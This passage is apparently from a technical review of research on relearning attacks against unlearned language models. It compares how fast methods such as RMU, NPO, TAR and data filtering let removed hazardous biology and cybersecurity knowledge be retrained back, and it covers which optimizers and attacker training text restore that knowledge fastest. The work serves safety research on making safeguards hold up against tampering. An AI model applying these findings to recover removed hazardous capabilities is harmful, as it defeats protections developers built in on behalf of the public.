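However, sharpening also sped up the model without unlearning fivefold, from 100 steps to 20, so part of the effect is a general acceleration of training. RMU and RepNoise sped up at least twentyfold, well beyond that, but GradDiff's speed-up is only known to be at least 2.6-fold because its original run stopped at the step limit. The models still differed after sharpening. RMU and RepNoise came close to the model without unlearning, while NPO took more than three times as many steps as that model and GradDiff almost ten times as many.

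A higher learning rate could produce nearly the same results. The last two columns have similar values for most models and rank them in almost the same order. One would expect this under Adam, because each update changes the small inserted weights by a larger fraction. The unmodified models also lacked these extra trainable layers, so adding them might have sped up training even without any change in curvature. To separate these effects, one could insert the same layers without rescaling, tune the learning rate separately for each version, and measure the top eigenvalue of the forget loss before and after.

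After sharpening, SAM offers no visible protection: the SAM model takes 70 steps to relearn, and the plain NPO model takes 73. If SAM's benefit came from flatness, sharpening should remove it. But at the higher learning rates the benefit was barely visible before sharpening, so there was little to remove.

### Optimizers that use curvature

An optimizer can also adapt to flat directions without any change to the model. AdaHessian and Sophia estimate the diagonal of the Hessian, or of the related Gauss-Newton matrix, and take relatively larger steps for weights with low curvature. Muon does not use a Hessian estimate. If low curvature protects an unlearned model from retraining, AdaHessian and Sophia should weaken that protection.

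Rosati and colleagues retrained six of the models with each optimizer. The counts below are for one learning rate per optimizer, and the limit for these runs was apparently 765 steps.

| Model | AdamW, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Sophia, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | AdamW, 10⁻⁶ | AdaHessian, 10⁻⁶ | Muon, 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 30 | 26 | 93 | 146 | 190 |
| RR | 33 | 36 | 300 | 140 | 383 |
| RMU | 40 | 46 | 510 (limit) | 183 | 633 |
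| RepNoise | 40 | 40 | 510 (limit) | 65 | 410 |
| NPO | 66 | 60 | 510 (limit) | 467 | 765 (limit) |
| TAR | 126 | 86 | 510 (limit) | 110 (all diverged) | 435 (some diverged) |
| GradDiff | 223 | 73 | 510 (limit) | 553 | 765 (limit) |

Rosati and colleagues interpret these results as further evidence for flat directions, because Sophia and AdaHessian often retrained the models faster than Adam, whereas Muon did not. The evidence from Sophia is weak because, at the same nominal learning rate, it needs about as many steps as AdamW on most of the models. It is much faster on GradDiff, but that comparison depends on the one AdamW run that reached the limit. The same nominal rate can also mean different step sizes in different optimizers.

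AdaHessian gives clearer support for RR, RMU and RepNoise. It slows the model without unlearning from 93 steps to 146, but reduces the step counts for all three unlearned models to near or below that number. RepNoise relearns in less than half as many steps as the model without unlearning. A general speed-up cannot explain these reductions, because the model without unlearning slowed down.

The averages and spreads suggest that one of two NPO runs relearned in 170 steps, while the other NPO run and two of three GradDiff runs reached the step limit. At higher learning rates both models relearned faster, but still more slowly than the baseline. Flatness in the diagonal of the Hessian therefore seems to explain at most part of their resistance to relearning. A diagonal estimate also misses flat directions that combine many weights.

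TAR's AdaHessian runs diverged at all three learning rates, with accuracy still near chance, while no run of the model without unlearning diverged. TAR was also the only model to diverge after mild sharpening. A sharply curved loss would explain both results, but so would easily damaged general language ability, since the test defines divergence as a doubling of perplexity. These results suggest that different methods resist relearning for different reasons, although Rosati and colleagues treat the earlier methods largely as one group. If so, the relation between curvature and step count may differ between methods.

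### A model that never saw the data

The comparison also includes a model that never underwent unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-weight Deep Ignorance models from scratch. For some versions, they first filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data. The strongly filtered version correctly answers 41% of the held-out WMDP questions before retraining. This is well above chance, so general knowledge or good guessing must account for some of the correct answers.

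At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the filtered model reached only 48% in 510 steps. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps, more than any of the nine Llama models needed at that rate. But the filtered model also differs from Llama in architecture and training, and its unfiltered counterpart does not train usefully below 10⁻⁵, so a fair comparison has to use that counterpart as the baseline.

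Larger batches had a clear effect here, unlike with the Llama models. At 10⁻⁵ they brought accuracy above 60% in about 200 steps, which Rosati and colleagues take as a sign of noisy gradients. The extra passes over the data may also matter. If a step means one weight update, this run went through the questions about 31 times instead of three.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) compared the filtered model with the unfiltered one. They retrained both with plain stochastic gradient descent for 293 updates, before and after rescaling weights in a way that leaves all outputs unchanged.

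| Model | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to train faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train slower | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model removes its slower start, and rescaling the unfiltered model makes it the slowest of all, although neither change adds or removes knowledge. Rescaling also lowers the unfiltered model's held-out accuracy after a fixed number of updates by 17 points, so a low score after retraining does not prove that the knowledge was absent.

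The paper suggests from this that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering, which goes further than the data support. After rescaling, the filtered model matches the unfiltered one on the training questions but is still six points behind on held-out questions, as one would expect if some knowledge were missing. That gap is uncertain, with only three seeds and a standard deviation of up to five points. In addition, only the filtered model was rescaled to train faster, and rescaling might speed up the unfiltered one too.

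The same paper includes an example in which relearning time varies even though curvature is constant. A model with a single weight θ learns one harmful example, with target 1 or −1, among many harmless ones with target 0. The loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the target, so the curvature is always 1. Suppose each original training step closes half the gap to its target, and each relearning step closes 1% of the remaining gap. Reducing the loss on the harmful example to 0.005 then takes 161 steps if that example came last in training, and 230 if it came long before the end, because the starting loss is higher in the second case. In experiments with Pythia-160M, recovery also tended to be faster when the target data came later in training. A study relating curvature to relearning steps would therefore have to control for the initial forget loss.

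### The missing direct measurement

No published study appears to measure both the Hessian's top eigenvalue and the number of relearning steps in the same language models. Rosati and colleagues measured both, but only in toy networks and with a learning rate they set from the eigenvalue. One likely reason for the gap is the compute needed to calculate the Hessian. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* describes earlier curvature-based immunization as not scalable for this reason. But estimating only the top eigenvalue takes about as much compute as a short relearning run, so compute does not rule out such a study.

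*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* offers the nearest substitute for a comparison of relearning steps. It covers 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, estimating the diagonal of the Hessian on the forget text before and after unlearning and measuring how much it changed relative to its original size. This relative change has a correlation of 0.72 with the accuracy that the models regained after a fixed amount of relearning. The paper does not claim that the change predicts relearning, and there are good reasons for caution.

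Three of the methods left the model almost unchanged, so there was nothing to relearn. The measured curvature of these models still changed by 22% to 23%, which is probably measurement noise. In the other eight models, curvature changed by similar amounts (49% to 58%), but the accuracy regained ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The correlation may therefore mainly reflect the difference between models that unlearning changed and models that it did not. The measure also ignores whether curvature rose or fell, and it doesn't include the top eigenvalue or the number of relearning steps.

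In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether fine-tuning changes the shape of a loss. They plotted a Llama-3 model's loss on harmful requests along two directions in weight space, before and after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The pattern of curvature changed by only 1.46%, compared with 20.37% for ordinary text. If the forget loss were equally stable during relearning, curvature measured on the unlearned model would stay useful for the whole run. But their measure is based on a correlation, so it would not detect a doubling of all the curvature. They also did not train on the harmful requests themselves, as a relearning run would.

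A direct study would need more models than the nine in the main comparison. With nine models, a rank correlation between eigenvalue and step count would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 30, about 0.36 would be enough. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors of relearning on 30 unlearned models, but curvature was not among them.

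## Other predictors of relearning speed

Relearning speed could also depend on which features unlearning changed, how far it moved them, what text the attacker trains on, and the order in which the developer removed the material. No relearning study of these factors measured the top eigenvalue of the forget loss. In one experiment, though, the eigenvalue was the same for all the runs being compared because they started from the same weights.

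### Which features unlearning changed

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* examines the model's activations with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components carry most of the variance of the feed-forward outputs on the forget set. Gradient ascent shifts the activations mostly along these components and barely along the minor, low-variance ones. Retraining often reverses over 90% of the change along dominant components, and much less along minor ones. NPO and RMU show the same pattern. The figures for minor components are less certain because computing them means dividing by changes close to zero.

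Two theorems account for the pattern. Write σ_k² for the variance of the activations along component k. According to the first theorem, the expected squared shift along that component during unlearning is proportional to σ_k², apart from a small noise term. The reason is that the unlearning gradients vary between examples in roughly the same directions as the activations. The second theorem gives the fraction of the shift that T relearning steps undo:

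$$\text{recovery}_k\;\approx\;1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where c is a constant. If cσ_k² is 0.1, undoing 90% of the shift takes 23 steps. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, it takes about 2,300.

Both proofs assume that activations respond linearly to changes in the weights, and that a training step on one input shifts the activations of every other input in the same way. If the second assumption held exactly, a model could not learn different things about different inputs, so the theorems are at best a rough guide.

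According to the paper, even a long relearning run might not restore the minor components, because they mostly encode details of single examples and their gradients cancel when training averages over a batch. With a batch of B examples, the signal-to-noise ratio is about √(Bρ/(1−ρ)), where ρ is the share of a component's variance that examples from the same context have in common. For a batch of 16, the ratio is 12 if ρ is 0.9 and 0.4 if ρ is 0.01.

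The proposed remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so only changes along minor components reduce the loss. The table shows accuracy on a held-out fifth of the WMDP questions before and after retraining on the other four fifths. The base method, MLP Breaking, makes the feed-forward outputs perpendicular to their original values. CIR, an earlier technique, removes widely shared directions from every weight update.

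| Method | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |

CIR accounts for most of the reduction in recovered accuracy, while MCU on its own lowers it by only one to four points. When added to CIR, SAM prevents recovery better than MCU on cybersecurity but worse on biology. Without CIR, SAM holds recovered biology accuracy to 48.5%, nine points lower than with MCU. These results are too mixed to show that working on activations generally prevents recovery better than smoothing the loss, as the paper concludes.

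A control experiment gives better evidence that the dominant components matter. When the method instead removed 32 mid-ranked components, the recovered cybersecurity accuracy was 36.9%, and when it removed 32 random directions, 37.6%. Both are about the same as with CIR alone. Another control compares two models that scored about 24% before retraining. The model with MCU recovered to 32.6%, and the one without it to 38.9%. However, the MCU model had gone through 208 unlearning steps and the other only 96, so its weights may simply have moved further.

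These experiments report recovered accuracy as the highest smoothed value over 100 passes of retraining. This is closer to the maximum accuracy retraining can recover than to the rate of recovery, so none of the experiments measures speed, although the second theorem is about rates.

### How far the activations moved

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores roughly the model's original performance, and irreversible if performance stays low. They applied a series of removal requests to the language model Yi-6B, one at a time, then retrained it on all the data it had unlearned. Before unlearning, its accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%. The table shows the results for gradient ascent.

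| Unlearning rate | Requests | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Accuracy before relearning does not predict which kind of forgetting has occurred. Two models unlearned with random labels both scored about zero, but one recovered to 80.8% and the other only to 4.3%.

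Xu and colleagues compared activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. They measured the angle between a layer's old and new first principal components and how far the average activation had moved along that component. They also measured centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of activations arrange the same inputs in the same way and 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. These measures stay near their original values or return to them in reversible cases, but in irreversible cases they change a lot, often across many layers, and do not return.

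Their fourth measure, the average squared gradient of each weight, estimates the Fisher information. It shrinks as the learning rate or the number of requests rises, and in the irreversible cases it stays small after relearning. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a flattening of the loss, which would fit the view that flat regions slow relearning. But when a model predicts badly, small gradients could equally indicate a plateau.

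A more basic problem with the irreversible cases is damage to the whole model. In the gradient-ascent run that recovered to only 2.1%, accuracy on the retain set had also fallen from 65.5% to zero, and relearning raised it to just 1.8%. That model's failure to relearn is therefore weak evidence about the removed text. Retraining may also have done harm. After six requests at the high rate, a model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain loss scored 77.0% on the forget set, and retraining on that set lowered its score to 61.6%.

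How far the weights moved could explain the results as well as flattening does. Xu and colleagues used AdamW, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of requests roughly indicates how far the weights could move. This product is 0.003 for the run that did not recover and at most 0.0005 for the other three in the table.

### What the attacker trains on

Results on an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that retraining restores more forgotten content when the new text is closer to it in topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that BLUR trained on each text collection for one pass, so larger collections produced more updates. When the paper compared collections over equal numbers of steps, using the best score reached during retraining, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even filler text in the style of "Lorem ipsum"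 restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

The paper's alternative is syntactic similarity, meaning similar wording and sentence structure. Its main test uses a Llama-2 model that had unlearned ten fictitious authors from TOFU. The target questions ask for an author's full name. One relearning set contains other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the other contains questions asking for the full names of different authors. Similarity is scored on a scale based on the number of character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, where 1 means identical. The questions about different authors' names score 0.45 against the target questions, and the other questions about the same authors score 0.23.

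After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the on-topic set restored none of the names, even after many steps. Retraining on name questions about other authors restored names within a few updates, although only the on-topic set contains the forgotten names.

Here curvature was fixed. Both relearning runs start from the same weights, so the loss on the target questions has the same Hessian, and no property of that Hessian alone can explain the difference. What differs is the gradient. To first order, a step with learning rate η on relearning data with gradient g_r lowers the target loss by

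$$\eta\;g_r^{\top}g_t$$

where g_t is the gradient of the target loss. The gradients of the name questions point in a direction much closer to g_t than those of the on-topic questions do. This holds for models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB.

The paper attributes the alignment to a template that the answers share, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning raises the loss on this template more than on the name itself. Retraining on similar sentences restores the template, and with it the name. Paraphrasing the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning reduces their similarity to the relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 unlearning steps on the paraphrased set, the names did not return.

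General damage to the model complicates this explanation. On questions about retained authors, the model unlearned on the original questions scored only 0.10 for word overlap with the right answers, while the one unlearned on paraphrases scored 0.41. Since the name questions came from the retain set, part of their effect may have been to repair this damage.

### The order of removal

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) split the forget set into parts A, B and C. They first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. They hypothesize that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses everything, so retraining on any part switches it off. Unlearning in stages should instead create several mechanisms, some of which survive such retraining.

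The test used Zephyr-7B, unlearned with RMU and then retrained on either WMDP questions or the corresponding plain text. The table shows the best accuracy reached during retraining, measured on a part of the forget set that the attacker did not have.

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, plain text | Layered RMU, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
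| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

The protection works in only one direction. Retraining on C recovers little of A, but retraining on A recovers slightly more of C than it does after ordinary RMU. Plain text also weakens the protection, further evidence that the relearning data matter.

In a small experiment, Qian and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognize clusters of points, made it forget two groups of points, A and B, and retrained it on B. Accuracy on A rose to 93% after ordinary unlearning and to 30% after layered unlearning. Because the features in logistic regression are fixed, two models that make the same predictions on B have the same gradients and Hessian at every step of retraining on B, and their scores for the points in A change by the same amount. The layered model must therefore have started with lower scores on A or with different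 predictions on B. Lower scores would not show up in the accuracy figures, because both models classified at most 2% of A correctly before relearning. The experiment did not measure curvature, but a higher starting loss on A is a likelier explanation for the smaller rise than any difference in curvature.

### Ease of unlearning

Two other studies bring in curvature or flatness directly, but they measure how easily a model forgets. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, start with a trained model at a minimum of its loss. Each unlearning step goes down the gradient on a batch of retained examples and up the gradient on a batch of examples to forget. Chang and Khanna ask when the randomness of the batches drives the weights away from the minimum. They prove that this happens if

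$$\lambda_{\max}(D)\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\eta\left((1-\alpha)\,n_f\sqrt{\tfrac{n_r}{B}-1}+\alpha\,n_r\sqrt{\tfrac{n_f}{B}-1}\right)}$$

Here D is a weighted average of the Hessians of the n_r retained and n_f forgotten examples, B is the batch size and α is the weight on forgetting. The coherence σ measures how closely the Hessians of individual examples align. The minimum is easier to leave when curvature is higher or coherence is lower.

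They tested the condition with artificial Hessians for 50 retained and 50 forgotten examples. They kept the top eigenvalue at 2 and varied coherence and batch size. At a learning rate of 1, the formula predicts that the weights leave if coherence is below about 141 with batches of 10, or below about 71 with batches of 25. The observed boundary was close to the predicted one, so the weights can stay or leave at the same top eigenvalue, depending on coherence and batch size.

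Chang and Khanna also argue that memorized examples are easier to forget, because each has its own noise and their Hessians align poorly. In an image classifier trained on slightly noisy pictures, 400 unlearning steps raised the forget loss to 1.4, compared with 5.5 when the noise variance was five times as high.

The threshold does not apply to relearning because it requires the gradient of every example to be zero at the start, whereas an unlearned model starts with a high forget loss and usually a nonzero gradient. Coherence might still play the same role near the end of a relearning run, when the weights approach a minimum. Low coherence, which makes forgetting easy, could then slow relearning by making small-batch training unstable at a lower learning rate.

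*Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) studies grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new data jumps long after it has fitted its training data. Liang and Li made networks saved before and after this jump unlearn images. When they removed 15% of the images in two classes, a small network saved after the jump needed 5 to 8 unlearning steps, while the version saved before it needed 15 to 20. When they removed 50%, the difference nearly disappeared.

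After grokking, the cosine similarity between the gradients on forgotten and retained images fell from 0.99 to 0.52 in the small network and from 0.999 to 0.43 in a larger one. Liang and Li also describe the loss around grokked models as flatter. They base this on the network's output having fewer linear pieces near each input, which describes how the output varies with the input, not with the weights.

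Control models trained with SAM reportedly showed some of the same benefits without full grokking, so flatness may explain part of the advantage, but apparently not all. The grokked networks had also trained five to six times longer, and the larger one started at 81% test accuracy, compared with 74% before the jump.

A model that forgets quickly may also relearn quickly. On a quadratic, at a fixed low learning rate, higher curvature speeds up both gradient ascent away from the minimum and gradient descent back to it. The number of unlearning steps therefore cannot measure resistance to relearning. Reduced overlap between the gradients on retained data and forget data is more likely to predict slow relearning. If training on retained data hardly affects the forget loss, relearning from harmless text should be slow, regardless of the top eigenvalue.

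### Curvature along particular directions

Some of these predictors may describe curvature in another form. On a quadratic loss, T steps of gradient descent with a small learning rate η shrink the displacement along a direction with curvature λ to roughly e^(−ηλT) of its initial size. The recovery formula for principal components has the same form, with the variance σ_k² in place of λ.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* makes this link explicit for CIR. A weight matrix W turns incoming activations a into outputs Wa. The curvature of the relearning loss along a change to W that connects input direction i to output direction j is approximately

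$$\lambda_{ij}\;\approx\;\alpha_i\,\beta_j$$

where α_i is the average squared activation along direction i and β_j is the average squared gradient along direction j. CIR removes the directions with the largest α and β from each unlearning update. What remains lies where curvature is low, so relearning undoes it slowly. In this account the dominant components are the steep directions, and avoiding them is a way of hiding from gradient descent. Rosati and colleagues' explanation, that existing methods leave the relearning gradient in weakly curved directions, is similar.

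The approximation is rough because it replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix and treats each layer separately. Adam would also cancel part of any difference in curvature.

Even if the account is right, the top eigenvalue is the wrong number to measure. As in the earlier quadratic example, it is the same whether unlearning moved the weights along a steep direction or a gentle one. If Δ is the difference between the original and the unlearned weights, a more relevant number is the curvature along it:

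$$\lambda_\Delta=\frac{\Delta^{\top}H\Delta}{\Delta^{\top}\Delta}$$

A developer has both sets of weights and could compute this with one Hessian-vector product. None of these studies reports it.

Curvature could also explain the results on relearning data, if the curvature of the attacker's relearning loss is included. Suppose the original weights minimize both the relearning loss and the target loss, and both losses are quadratic, with Hessians H_r and H_t. The inner product of the two gradients at the unlearned model is then ΔᵀH_rH_tΔ, where Δ is the displacement from the original weights. This product is large when both losses curve strongly along the same part of Δ. Sentences with the same structure as the target may therefore be effective because their loss is steep in the directions where unlearning moved the weights. In practice, the original weights may not minimize the relearning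 loss, and nobody has compared the two Hessians.

Distance from the minimum and starting loss can affect relearning speed even when curvature is the same. For gradient descent on a quadratic, starting ten times further from the minimum adds a fixed number of steps, which depends on the curvature. Under Adam, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the distance. A model can therefore take longer to relearn than another with an identical Hessian if unlearning has moved it a long way or left the forgotten answers with a very low probability.
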